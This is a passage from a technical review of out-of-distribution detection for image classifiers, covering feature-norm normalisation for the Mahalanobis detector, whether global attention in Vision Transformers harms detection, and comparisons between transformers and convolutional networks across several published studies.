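On SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis distance rose with the feature norm for both ID and OOD images. Müller and Hein then changed the norms of only the OOD features. The detector flagged every OOD image when they doubled the length of the vectors and accepted every one when they halved it. It still accepted all of them when they shrank the vectors to zero, even though a zero vector contains no information about the image.

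They attribute this to large differences in average norm between classes. The likely mechanism is that classes with short vectors have averages near the origin, while classes with long, scattered vectors inflate the shared covariance. Any feature vector near the origin then appears close to a class with short vectors.

To fix this, they divide every feature vector by its norm, $\hat z = z / \lVert z \rVert$. The detector then estimates the class averages and the covariance from the normalised training features, and normalises each test image's features in the same way.

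An invented example with two features shows the effect. Class A has four training images, with features (2.4, 0.7), (2.4, −0.7), (12, 3.5) and (12, −3.5). The norms are 2.5 or 12.5, but every vector is within about 16 degrees of the horizontal axis. Class B has the same vectors with the coordinates swapped, so its vectors point nearly straight up. The class averages are (7.2, 0) and (0, 7.2), and the shared variance is 14.7 for each feature, with no correlation. Two OOD images have feature vectors that point halfway between the two classes.

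| Image | Features | Squared distance, plain | Squared distance, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, short vector | (2.4, 0.7) | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| ID, long vector | (12, 3.5) | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| OOD, short vector | (3, 3) | 1.8 | 14.4 |
| OOD, long vector | (9, 9) | 5.7 | 14.4 |

With plain features, the short OOD vector is closer to a class average than the long ID vector is, so a threshold that accepts all the ID images also accepts the short OOD vector. The same threshold flags the other OOD vector, (9, 9), even though it points in the same direction. Normalisation turns both OOD vectors into (0.71, 0.71) and reduces the shared variance to 0.039, because differences in vector length no longer add to the spread within each class. Both OOD images then have a squared distance seven times that of any ID image.

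(The example illustrates only the effect of length. With two features, it can't reproduce the better match between class variances that Müller and Hein found in real networks. On SwinV2-B, normalisation lowered the variance-deviation score from 0.26 to 0.12, and on DeiT3-B/16 from 0.24 to 0.15. The augreg ViT stayed at 0.05.)

### Where the explanation is incomplete

Short feature vectors can't explain all the missed images. In an appendix, Müller and Hein report that natural OOD images, such as those in NINCO, tend to have larger feature norms than ImageNet images. Short vectors come mainly from synthetic noise.

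Long ID vectors probably cause some of the detector's errors. In the example, the ID image at 2.4 moves the threshold far enough out that the detector accepts the OOD image with the short vector. SwinV2-B's rejections of ID images are consistent with this. With plain features, the ID images rejected at the 95% threshold came from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and after normalisation they came from 728. Random rejections would include images from about 900 classes, so the plain detector's errors were concentrated in certain classes.

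The explanation also applies less directly to the standard ViT and ConvNeXt, whose feature vectors all have the same length before the last layer normalisation applies its gain and bias. The gain and bias do not affect the plain Mahalanobis distance, because the class means and covariance change with the features and cancel them out, so the detector gives the same scores as it would on the equal-length vectors.

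In these networks, varying norms are therefore better understood as a sign that the Gaussian model fits badly than as a separate cause of errors. Dividing each feature vector by its norm can still help, because the divisor differs from image to image, so no fixed covariance matrix can cancel the division. In Swin and SwinV2, the vectors can differ in length even before the gain and bias are applied.

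### Results on 44 checkpoints

Müller and Hein tested normalisation on 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. The average FPR95 across all the classifiers and OpenOOD's five image sets fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, with improvements on 41 classifiers. On NINCO alone, the average fell from 53.8% to 42.9%. SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, which matches the augreg ViT with plain features.

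The table shows selected results, with FPR95 averaged over the five sets. "Pretrained" means pretrained on ImageNet-21k before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. The models in the two "augreg" rows and the "augreg2" row were also pretrained this way.

| Checkpoint | ImageNet accuracy | Plain Mahalanobis | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, pretrained | 87.1 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| SwinV2-B | 84.6 | 47.9 | 40.1 |
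| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | 86.3 | 33.6 | 24.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84.4 | 54.2 | 44.6 |
| Mixer-B/16, pretrained | 76.6 | 63.3 | 52.5 |
| ResNet-50, newer torchvision weights | 80.9 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 78.7 | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 84.5 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| ViT-L/16, augreg | 85.8 | 21.0 | 23.9 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 85.1 | 54.2 | 38.2 |

The three checkpoints that got worse are the ResNet-50 with the newer weights and the two augreg ViTs. The ViTs fit the explanation, because their feature norms already varied little and their class variances already matched. Normalisation therefore had nothing to correct in the ViTs, and it may have removed some useful information.

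Normalisation lowered the ResNet-50's FPR95 on the two near-OOD sets from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised it on the three far-OOD sets from 32.2% to 43.0%. Its average AUROC rose from 86.5% to 87.5%. ResNet-101 also improved on near-OOD images and got worse on far-OOD ones, so on these networks the feature norm seems to help detect images that look very different from ImageNet's.

Normalising features to unit length isn't enough by itself. The nearest-neighbour detector in this comparison also normalised its features, but its FPR95 averaged 48.9%, 14 points higher than the normalised Mahalanobis detector's. ViM, the best of the detectors unrelated to Mahalanobis, averaged 41.9%.

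The relative Mahalanobis detector, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all training images, gained less from normalisation, with its average FPR95 falling from 41.8% to 38.9%. Normalisation also helped the standard detector on all eight networks that Müller and Hein tested with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, lowering the average FPR95 from 52.5% to 44.1%.

Two later papers repeated the comparison. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) tested torchvision's ResNet-50, Swin-B and ViT-B. Normalisation lowered their average FPR95 from 62.86% to 47.42% and raised their average AUROC from 80.24% to 87.75%. The drop in FPR95 is twice the average that Müller and Hein found, although three networks are a small sample.

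*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) reports much smaller gains. Across 21 transformer checkpoints, average FPR95 fell from 40.4% to 37.6%, and on NINCO only from 46.5% to 45.0%. Four of the 21 got worse, again including the augreg ViT-B and ViT-L.

Their absolute figures are not comparable with those of Müller and Hein. They report an accuracy of 78.5% for the augreg ViT-B/16, against 84.5% in the earlier paper, although both name the same checkpoint, probably because the two teams prepared the images differently. For a ViT-B/16 pretrained with image captions (CLIP), the two papers' results differ before normalisation (33.5% and 43.2%) but nearly agree after it (27.8% and 28.1%). The benefit of normalisation therefore depends partly on how well the plain detector did in a given set-up.

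Janiak and colleagues also tried partial normalisation, dividing by a power of the norm:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert^{\beta}}.$$

Setting $\beta$ to 0 leaves the features unchanged, and setting it to 1 gives every vector length 1. The best value varied widely between networks and OOD sets, and was sometimes above 1 or below 0. Choosing $\beta$ for each network from measurements of ID features alone gave an average FPR95 of 37.2%, barely better than the 37.6% from full normalisation. This avoided the losses on the augreg ViTs, but on EVA02-L, a large transformer, it was worse than both plain and fully normalised features.

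### Synthetic noise

NINCO also comes with 17 sets of synthetic images, including plain black and single-colour ones, as a basic check that any detector should pass. These images contain little variation, so they often produce weak activations and short feature vectors. Müller and Hein counted a detector as failing a test if it accepted at least 10% of the images in that set.

With plain features, the pretrained SwinV2-B failed 10 of the 17 tests and the CLIP ViT-B/16 failed 14. With normalised features, both passed all 17. Over the 39 checkpoints with published results, normalisation reduced the average number of failures from 9.1 to 3.3. These results agree with the scaling experiment, in which the detector accepted everything near the origin.

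Some networks failed about as often after normalisation. ConvNeXt-B without pretraining went from 16 failures to 15, and a DeiT3-B/16 without pretraining went from 14 to 15. Normalisation removes all differences in vector length, so short vectors can't be the main reason these two networks accept noise.

The torchvision versions of ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 passed every test with plain features. Convolution alone does not explain this, because ConvNeXt-B is also convolutional and did not pass every test. A ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, failed all 17 tests with plain features and passed all 17 with normalised ones.

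### Grouping the results by architecture

Architecture predicts these results poorly. Six of the 44 checkpoints are ViT-B/16s, and their FPR95 with plain features ranged from 25.7% to 54.2%. The two ResNet-50s were further apart, at 49.5% and 95.5%. ConvNeXt-B and SwinV2-B, which have different architectures, differed by 8 percentage points when both were pretrained and by 6 when neither was.

The two ViT-B/16 checkpoints at the ends of that range, augreg and augreg2, make the cleanest comparison because they started from the same pretrained weights. Their fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k used different learning rates and augmentations. This raised FPR95 from 25.7% for augreg to 54.2% for augreg2, while accuracy improved slightly, from 84.5% to 85.1%. Feature norms vary strongly across and within classes in augreg2 but hardly vary in augreg. Normalisation narrowed the FPR95 gap from 28.5 points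 to 9.9.

Training alone can therefore determine whether a detector works on a given architecture, as with ResNet-50's two torchvision recipes. Müller and Hein do not identify which part of the augreg recipe keeps the features so close to the Gaussian model.

Pretraining also mattered more than the choice between convolution and attention. With normalised features, the FPR95 of the pretrained ConvNeXt-B was 20 points lower than that of the version without pretraining. For SwinV2-B the difference was 13 points, though the pretrained version also takes larger input images. The two checkpoints with the lowest average FPR95, out of 44, were both pretrained: the transformer EVA02-L (17.7%) and the convolutional ConvNeXtV2-L (18.8%).

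There is very little evidence on MLP-Mixers. Müller and Hein tested only one, a Mixer-B/16, and neither Kim and Yoon nor Janiak and colleagues tested any. Even after normalisation, the Mixer-B/16 had the highest FPR95 of the 44 checkpoints, at 52.5%, and failed 10 of the 17 noise tests. It also had the second-lowest classification accuracy, so it may detect poorly because it is a weak classifier rather than because of its design. The published variance-deviation scores don't include it, so the main evidence that the Gaussian model fitted its unnormalised features badly is that normalisation lowered its FPR95 from 63.3% to 52.5%.

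The normalised detector was still the best of the 16 tried on this Mixer. Its FPR95 was 19 points lower than softmax's 71.5%, so the Mixer's features separate OOD images better than its softmax confidence does.

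## Whether global attention is to blame

Attention is the most obvious difference between a Vision Transformer and ResNet-50, so it may be what makes OOD images harder to detect. Suppose a photograph shows an unfamiliar beetle on an ordinary leaf. In ViT, every patch can draw on every other from the first layer on, so information from the few beetle patches can mix with information from the many leaf patches. After twelve layers, the class token may look much like that of a training image with a familiar insect on a leaf. In a convolutional network, early layers combine only neighbouring positions, so evidence of the beetle's odd texture could stay separate from the leaf.

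If that were right, ViT's final features would be similar for ID and OOD images, and no detector using only those features could fully recover the difference. Repairing SCALE's ratio or retraining the final layer would then have limited value.

No published paper appears to argue outright that global attention makes OOD detectors less reliable. Research on how transformers pass information between patches supports part of that claim. But a 2021 paper argued that global context makes OOD images easier to detect.

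### Mixing within one image

Attention replaces part of each patch's vector with a weighted average of other vectors, and repeated averaging tends to make vectors alike. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, prove a version of this for a simplified transformer without MLPs or normalisation. Let $h_i$ be the vector of patch $i$, $h_C$ that of the class token, and $a_{ij}$ the attention that patch $i$ pays to patch $j$. They assume that the class token keeps its direction and doubles in length at each layer. The difference between a patch and the class token then becomes

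$$h_i' - h_C' = (h_i - h_C) + \sum_j a_{ij}\,(h_j - h_C).$$

If every patch gives at least a share $\varepsilon$ of its attention to the class token, the weights in the sum add up to at most $1 - \varepsilon$. The largest difference therefore grows by a factor of at most $2 - \varepsilon$, while the class token's length grows by a factor of 2. Relative to that length, the largest difference $\rho$ shrinks:

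$$\rho' \le \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\rho.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, twelve layers reduce it to at most 54% of its starting value.

Ma and colleagues also measured this flow of information in DINOv2-L, a large ViT trained without labels. In 100 photographs, they picked out background patches that received more of the class token's attention than any patch of the main objects. Around layer 15, about 40% of these background patches' own attention went to the class token. A few layers later, their vectors grew to an average length of 523, compared with 57 for foreground patches. Capping attention to the class token at 10% reduced the background average to 173, and blocking it entirely reduced it to 124. The foreground average fell only to 51.

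In a real network, attention does carry global information into patches that show nothing of interest. This makes the patches more like their own image's class token, but it does not necessarily make two images more alike. If one image's class token points along (1, 0) and another's along (0, 1), the two images stay just as far apart even after complete mixing within each. The attention explanation requires that similar patches within each image lead to similar images, and the proof does not show this.

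### Local information in ViT and ResNet

The explanation also depends on convolution keeping local evidence separate. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared the layers of several ViTs and ResNets, most of them trained on 300 million images. The early layers fit this assumption, since some attention heads in ViT's lowest layers attended locally and others across the whole image, while ResNet's receptive fields grew gradually.

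In the last layers, ViT kept local information more separate than ResNet did, which does not fit the explanation that global attention is to blame. Raghu and colleagues compared the final vector at each position with every patch of the input. In ViT, a vector from the interior of the image was most similar to the patch at its own position. In ResNet, the vectors were about equally similar to patches across a broad area.

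ViT's skip connections help keep its patches localised, because they carry much of each patch's earlier vector forward unchanged. Pooling also plays a part. ResNet averages over all positions, so training encourages each position to contain information about the class, whereas in ViT only the class token needs to contain it. When Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT with average pooling instead of a class token, its patches became much less localised. Comparing ViT with ResNet therefore doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because the two also differ in pooling.

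Training data also affected how global the attention was. ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 did not learn to attend locally in their early layers when trained only on ImageNet. If global mixing is harmful, this could be one reason large-scale pretraining improves detection, but pretraining also changes many other things.

In any case, local evidence in ResNet-50 helps a detector that works on penultimate features only if it survives the final average over positions.

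ViT may discard more of the evidence than ResNet does on the way to its final features. If so, a detector that also uses earlier layers should help ViT much more. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) provide relevant measurements for 38 checkpoints in *Representation Trajectories Matters*. They trained a small network to predict how an ID image's features change from one layer to the next, relative to the average for its class. An image whose features change in unexpected ways gets a high OOD score. They add this score, with a fixed weight, to that of an existing detector.

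The extra score lowered FPR95 by an average of 4.33 percentage points for the normalised Mahalanobis detector and 8.75 for the nearest-neighbour detector. The gains did not follow the type of architecture. The nearest-neighbour detector improved by 20.95 points on DeiT3-B and 10.49 on an augreg ViT-B, both of which have 12 global-attention layers, but got 0.84 points worse on Swin-B. ResNet-50 improved on every benchmark with every detector, by as much as 17.03 points with the relative Mahalanobis detector, so its final features evidently omit a lot of useful evidence too.

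De la Jara and colleagues caution that these checkpoints differ in pretraining, size and optimisation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture. Still, nothing in it suggests that only models with global attention lose evidence between layers.

### The case for global context

Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2021), in *OODformer*, expected global attention to help OOD detection. They reasoned that an object is recognisable by attributes in different parts of the image, such as a truck's wheels and cab, and that attention can relate these attributes wherever they are. An OOD object lacks some of them or combines them in unfamiliar ways, so its class token should lie far from those of the known classes.

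One study fine-tuned pretrained transformers on a small ID dataset and measured the Mahalanobis distance from an image's class token to the nearest class average, using a separate covariance matrix for each class. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, AUROC was 96.1% for ViT-B/16 and 73.7% for a ResNet. With softmax confidence as the score instead, AUROC was 88.9% for ViT-B/16 and 69.3% for the ResNet.

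Much of that gap could be due to pretraining. The ResNet in the main comparison seems to have had none, because its CIFAR-10 results are identical to those listed elsewhere for an unpretrained ResNet-101. Koner and colleagues also tested pretrained ResNets, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data:

| Network | Pretraining | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 95.4 | 87.5 |
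| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 97.1 | 89.9 |
| DeiT-T/16 | ImageNet | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| DeiT-S/16 | ImageNet | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 98.6 | 98.6 |

The fairest comparison is between DeiT-S/16 and the pretrained ResNet-50, which have similar accuracy. DeiT-S/16 was ahead by 6.7 points. Even the smaller DeiT-T/16 was ahead of this ResNet-50 by 4.5 points, despite being a less accurate classifier. DeiT's training uses heavier augmentation, so these results don't prove that global attention caused the advantage. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that global attention generally makes ID and OOD images alike, as is the finding in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, 2023) that a subset of ViTs detected unseen classes better than any other of 525 ImageNet classifiers.

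Koner and colleagues supported their interpretation with attention maps. The class token attended mostly to the truck in an image of a truck, which was an ID class, but mostly to the sky and water in an image of a mountain, which was OOD. In a later paper, *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, Kuang and Wong (2026) displayed maps for DeiT and DeiT3 on ImageNet and iNaturalist images and reported that the maps did not appear to vary greatly on OOD data. Both sets of maps are illustrations rather than measurements, and neither establishes how attention affects the detection score.

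Kuang and Wong also provide a better check on the role of training, because they compared small ViTs with the same architecture. They used softmax confidence to detect OOD images and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, with OOD images as the positive class. At full numerical precision, pretraining on the larger ImageNet-22k improved this measure by 7.6 points for one pair of ViTs. For a pair of DeiT3 networks, the version trained only on ImageNet-1k was better by 3.3 points. All four networks use global attention, so attention can't account for either difference.

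### A sparse-code detector on ViT and Swin

In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) also use global context to explain why their new detector does better on ViT-B/16 than on Swin-T. The detector starts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few active units. The autoencoder expands ViT's class token from 768 values to 7,680 units, keeps the 128 strongest and sets the rest to zero. Oh, Shin and Kim train it on ImageNet training images and leave the ViT unchanged.

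The detector then works as follows:

1. Average the unit activations over the training images of each class, which gives a profile for the class.
2. Keep the 15% of units with the highest averages in that profile, or 1,152 units. These are the core units of the class.
3. For a new image, find the class that ViT predicts and read the image's activations on the core units of that class.
4. Divide the image's activations by their sum, and do the same for the class profile, so that each list adds up to 1.
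5. Measure how far the two lists differ.

If $P_i$ is the image's share for core unit $i$ and $Q_i$ is the class's share, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

A high score means OOD. Suppose a class has four core units, with average activations of 8, 4, 2 and 2. Their shares of the total are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. An ID image with activations of 9, 4, 2 and 1 scores 0.02. An OOD image with activations of 2, 2, 2 and 2 scores 0.17, because its activation is spread too evenly. An image with activations of 4, 2, 1 and 1 would score zero, because the detector compares only the shares and ignores the overall strength of the activations.

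Oh and colleagues chose this score because OOD images tended to activate the core units of their predicted class, but with a flatter profile than ID images. On both networks, their detector had the lowest average FPR95 of those they tested. The table lists some results on OpenOOD's image sets, with FPR95 first and AUROC second.

| Detector | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse profile | 40.96 / 87.26 | 43.59 / 86.03 |
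| Relative Mahalanobis | 43.40 / 87.60 | 43.91 / 86.73 |
| Nearest neighbour | 47.35 / 84.13 | 49.29 / 82.29 |
| ViM | 47.02 / 86.51 | 44.68 / 86.08 |
| Softmax | 63.75 / 81.03 | 57.87 / 82.47 |
| ReAct | 66.15 / 79.12 | 54.59 / 83.29 |

(The paper's main text gives 43.99% for the sparse-profile detector on Swin-T, but the results on the five image sets average 43.59%.)

FPR95 for the new detector was 2.6 points higher on Swin-T than on ViT-B/16. Oh and colleagues attribute the difference to Swin's local windows and patch merging, which they think produce features with weaker global consistency and less sharply peaked class profiles. If they are right, less global attention makes detection slightly harder, whereas the attention explanation implies that it should make detection easier.

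Oh and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing Swin's windows, and there are others. Swin-T is much smaller than ViT-B/16, and it averages over positions instead of using a class token. They also chose the number of units and the number kept active based on results on ViT-B/16, so other settings might suit Swin-T better.

They described the problem as an interaction with their method rather than a basic limitation of Swin-T. Results for the other detectors support this, since neither network was consistently easier for them. Nine of the 15 had a lower FPR95 on Swin-T than on ViT-B/16. Softmax, ReAct and other detectors that depend on the logits tended to do better on Swin-T, while the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis detectors did slightly worse. DICE had the largest increase in FPR95, from 65.23% on ViT-B/16 to 94.98% on Swin-T.

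Oh and colleagues also obtained an FPR95 of 40.50% on a DINOv2 network, and took this as evidence that their detector benefits from globally coherent features. But this is only half a percentage point lower than on ViT-B/16, and DINOv2 was trained very differently from the other two networks.

### Predictions for four kinds of mixing

The competing explanations predict different results for ViT, Swin, MLP-Mixer and ConvNeXt. Mixer is especially informative because it combines information from the whole image without attention. Swin is a less clean test because the last two of Swin-T's 12 blocks use global attention.

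| Explanation | ViT | Swin | Mixer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global attention harms detection | Harmed | Less harmed | Not harmed | Not harmed |
| Any global mixing harms detection | Harmed | Less harmed | Harmed | Not harmed |
| Global context helps detection | Helped | Less helped | Helped | Not helped |
| Negative features make pruning harmful | ASH-S can fail | ASH-S can fail | ASH-S can fail | ASH-S can fail |

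ASH-S accepted nearly every OOD image on at least one version of each of these four architectures, including Guglielmo and Masana's ConvNeXt-B, which has no global mixing. This failure therefore requires neither attention nor global mixing. The explanation based on negative features fits all four cases.

The normalised Mahalanobis detector better shows how separable the images are, because it works fairly well on most of these networks. In Müller and Hein's tests of versions pretrained on ImageNet-21k, its FPR95 rose from ConvNeXt-B to SwinV2-B to the augreg ViT-B/16. That order would fit global attention doing a little harm, but the range is only 4 points, less than half the gap between two ViT-B/16s fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. The Mixer-B/16's much worse result is weak evidence about global attention, because that network is also a weak classifier.

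*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) studied a different problem, in which an attacker alters a small region of an image to cause a wrong classification. ViT was more vulnerable than convolutional networks, while Swin was about as robust as they were and Mixer was comparable to ResNet. The paper attributes ViT's weakness to self-attention. These results match the first row of the table and show how the evidence might look if global attention were responsible. The failures of ASH-S do not follow this pattern.

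### Changing only the mixing operation

A direct test would train four networks that differ only in how they combine information from different positions: global attention, windowed attention, token-mixing MLPs or convolution. All four would have the same training images, training recipe, approximate size and final layers (averaging over positions, then layer normalisation, then a linear layer). No published OOD study appears to have done this.

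*MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision* (2021) offers a suitable design for testing whether global attention is to blame. It treats attention as one interchangeable part of a more general architecture, and replacing attention with average pooling still gave competitive accuracy. Its successor, *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (2022), tried several other ways of mixing information between image patches in the same framework, including separable convolution and attention. A version with random mixing reached 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet, only 1 point more than a version with no mixing operation. Models can therefore mix information very differently and still have similar accuracy, which would make it easier to compare detection between equally good classifiers.

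The experiment should include a version of each network trained without label smoothing, mixup or CutMix, because these techniques can damage the logits enough to hide a smaller effect of attention. It should also repeat each training run, since results can vary between runs. Testing softmax, energy and ASH-S would show how the mixing operation affects detectors that use the logits, while the nearest-neighbour and normalised Mahalanobis detectors would test the features more directly. If the networks with global attention did worse on all five detectors at similar accuracy, that would support the attention explanation. If they did worse only on energy and ASH-S, the cause would more likely be how those detectors use the features.

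Restricting attention in an already trained ViT would take less compute than training separate networks. The cap that Ma and colleagues used leaves every weight unchanged, so a researcher could run the same detectors with and without it. But that cap blocks only the flow from the class token to the patches. Testing global mixing more generally would require limiting each patch's attention to its neighbours, and a network trained with global attention might then classify badly. Any loss in detection could come from that damage rather than from the narrower attention, so training separate networks would give a clearer answer.

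## Comparisons in which transformers detect better

In 2021, Vision Transformers set the record on one of the hardest standard tests of OOD detection, and for a time most published comparisons favoured transformers. These comparisons mostly used detectors that do not modify the network's features, and many of the transformers were pretrained on far more images than ImageNet-1k contains. Later studies gave convolutional networks the same pretraining and removed faulty images from the test sets.

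### CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) raised the best published AUROC from about 85% to 96% with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. Both datasets consist of small photographs of everyday subjects, and some of their classes are similar, such as the buses and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100 and the cars and other trucks in CIFAR-10.

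They started from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has nearly 22,000 classes, and fine-tuned all the weights on CIFAR-100. They then applied the Mahalanobis detector to the penultimate features. They fine-tuned the ViTs without data augmentation because this gave better features, so this stage did not use mixup, which can damage the logits.

| Network | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, softmax |
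|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ResNet-50 | 87.01 | 81.71 | 81.15 |
| BiT, ResNet-101, three times as wide | 91.55 | 90.10 | 83.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.95 | 95.53 | 91.89 |
| ViT-B/16 with ResNet layers in front | 91.71 | 96.23 | 92.08 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 90.40 | 95.31 | 90.22 |

ViT-B/16 beat the previous record even with plain softmax confidence as the detector. It was also compared with two versions of BiT (Big Transfer), a family of ResNet variants, which were likewise pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The larger BiT was slightly more accurate than ViT-B/16, but its AUROC with the Mahalanobis detector was 5 points lower. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, ViT-B/16 had an AUROC of 98.42%, against 95.52% for the better BiT.

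The Mixer has no attention but came within 0.3 points of ViT-B/16, so it seems to share whatever gave ViT its lead over BiT. The much smaller Mixer that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR did worse than a convolutional network, which suggests that pretraining or size matters a great deal for this architecture.

Fort and colleagues took the results as evidence that pretraining helps ViT and Mixer more than it helps BiT. That is plausible, but the comparison includes no versions of these networks without pretraining, so it doesn't measure how much each one gained. BiT's pretraining recipe may also have differed from the others, even though the data were the same.

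The kind of pretraining mattered. A ViT-B/16 pretrained without labels, using a method called DINO, reached an AUROC of 88.78%, lower than that of the larger BiT. The DINO model was less accurate than a ViT-B/16 pretrained with labels, so Fort and colleagues stopped fine-tuning the second model early, when the two were about equally accurate. The model pretrained with labels still had an AUROC of 93.05%. They attribute the difference to labels, although the two checkpoints came from different training projects and may differ in other ways.

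(The false positive rates published with this work are not comparable with FPR95 in its usual form, because they treat OOD as the positive class. They give the share of ID images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images. In the earlier example with 20 ID and five OOD images, that share would be 45%, whereas the usual FPR95 is 40%.)

### Convolutional networks with the same pretraining

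In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022), Pinto, Torr and Dokania argued that most earlier comparisons were unfair to one side or the other. Some compared transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k with convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1k. Another trained the transformer DeiT with a simpler recipe, for 100 epochs instead of 300, to match a ResNet-50, which made DeiT much less accurate. None included ConvNeXt, which was new.

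The study compared 13 networks from four families: BiT, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin. All were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, each with the recipe its designers had chosen. The study didn't match networks by number of parameters, which it treated as a poor guide to capacity. For example, ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 both have about 300 million parameters, but ViT-L/16 needs four times as much computation and is more accurate.

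These controls are suitable for choosing between trained networks, but they don't isolate the effect of architecture. The training recipe can change detection a lot even when the architecture stays the same, as it did for the two sets of ResNet-50 weights.

The OOD images came from ImageNet-O. The table lists eight of the networks. AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, with either OOD or ID images as the positive class.

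| Network | ImageNet accuracy | AUROC | AUPR, OOD positive | AUPR, ID positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smallest | 74.03 | 65.17 | 23.30 | 90.15 |
| BiT, largest | 78.16 | 80.07 | 44.25 | 94.39 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.53 | 85.72 | 59.15 | 95.53 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 86.58 | 90.04 | 68.50 | 97.19 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.01 | 79.89 | 36.77 | 95.26 |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.38 | 90.60 | 64.58 | 97.85 |
| Swin-B | 84.71 | 83.74 | 52.93 | 95.29 |
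| Swin-L | 85.83 | 87.76 | 62.51 | 96.55 |

The best transformer and the best convolutional network had almost the same AUROC. ConvNeXt-B beat Swin-B and ConvNeXt-L beat Swin-L, while ViT-L/16 scored slightly higher than all the other models. Pinto and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks can detect OOD images as well as transformers.

Two of the results need care. ImageNet-O's bias against ResNet-50 may extend to the closely related BiT networks. ViT-B/16's accuracy of 78.01% is well below Müller and Hein's figure, as it was in the tests by Janiak and colleagues. Image preparation may again be the reason, and it could have hurt detection too.

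The AUPR columns show how much the choice of measure can affect a comparison. Precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags. Precision depends on the ratio of OOD to ID images, which was 2,000 to 10,000 in this test. A detector that flags 80% of these OOD images (1,600) and 10% of the ID images (1,000) has a precision of 62%. With 10,000 images of each kind, its precision would be 89%.

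AUROC compares rates within each group, so it stays the same in both cases. It also stays the same if ID and OOD swap roles, but AUPR changes. Random guessing on this test would give an AUPR of about 17% with OOD as the positive class and 83% with ID. BiT's smallest network trails ViT-L/16 by 41 AUPR points when OOD is positive and by 8 when ID is positive. The choice of positive class can also change the ranking, as ConvNeXt-XL beats ViT-L/16 when OOD is positive but loses to it when ID is positive.

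Pinto and colleagues therefore prefer AUROC unless a particular application gives a reason to care more about one kind of mistake. Someone who knows roughly how rare OOD images will be in use has such a reason, because they can use precision to estimate what share of alarms will be false. But they can't get that estimate from an AUPR computed on a benchmark with an arbitrary proportion of OOD images. Kuang and Wong used AUPR for the differences they reported between small ViTs and between DeiT3 networks, so the size of those differences depends partly on the proportion of OOD images in the test data.

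Pinto and colleagues suggest that the design choices ConvNeXt borrows from transformers, such as layer normalisation, may have closed the gap in robustness, but they warn that the networks differ in too many ways to be sure. ASH-S, a pruning method that is one of the best detectors for ResNet-50, fails on ConvNeXt, so pruning can fail even on a network that otherwise does well at OOD detection.

### Test sets that contain the known classes

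A detector's measured error rate is only as accurate as the OOD labels. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet-1k and found that many showed an ImageNet class.

| OOD set | Share of images showing an ImageNet-1k class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
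| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole category overlaps, as with the hayfield class in Places and the hay class in ImageNet-1k. In other cases only a particular photograph overlaps, such as a picture of stripes in Textures that shows a zebra. CIFAR has similar errors. The CIFAR-10 images that a ViT trained on CIFAR-100 scored as most in-distribution included a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer. CIFAR-100 has classes for both animals, so the test counted the ViT's correct results as errors.

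Such images raise every network's error rate, but they penalise good networks more, because a good network is more likely to recognise the known object. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a flying fox with oranges, an ImageNet class, in the background. A ViT recognised the oranges confidently enough to accept the image, which counted as a false positive. ResNet-50 mistook the picture for a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that its detector flagged the image, which counted as correct.

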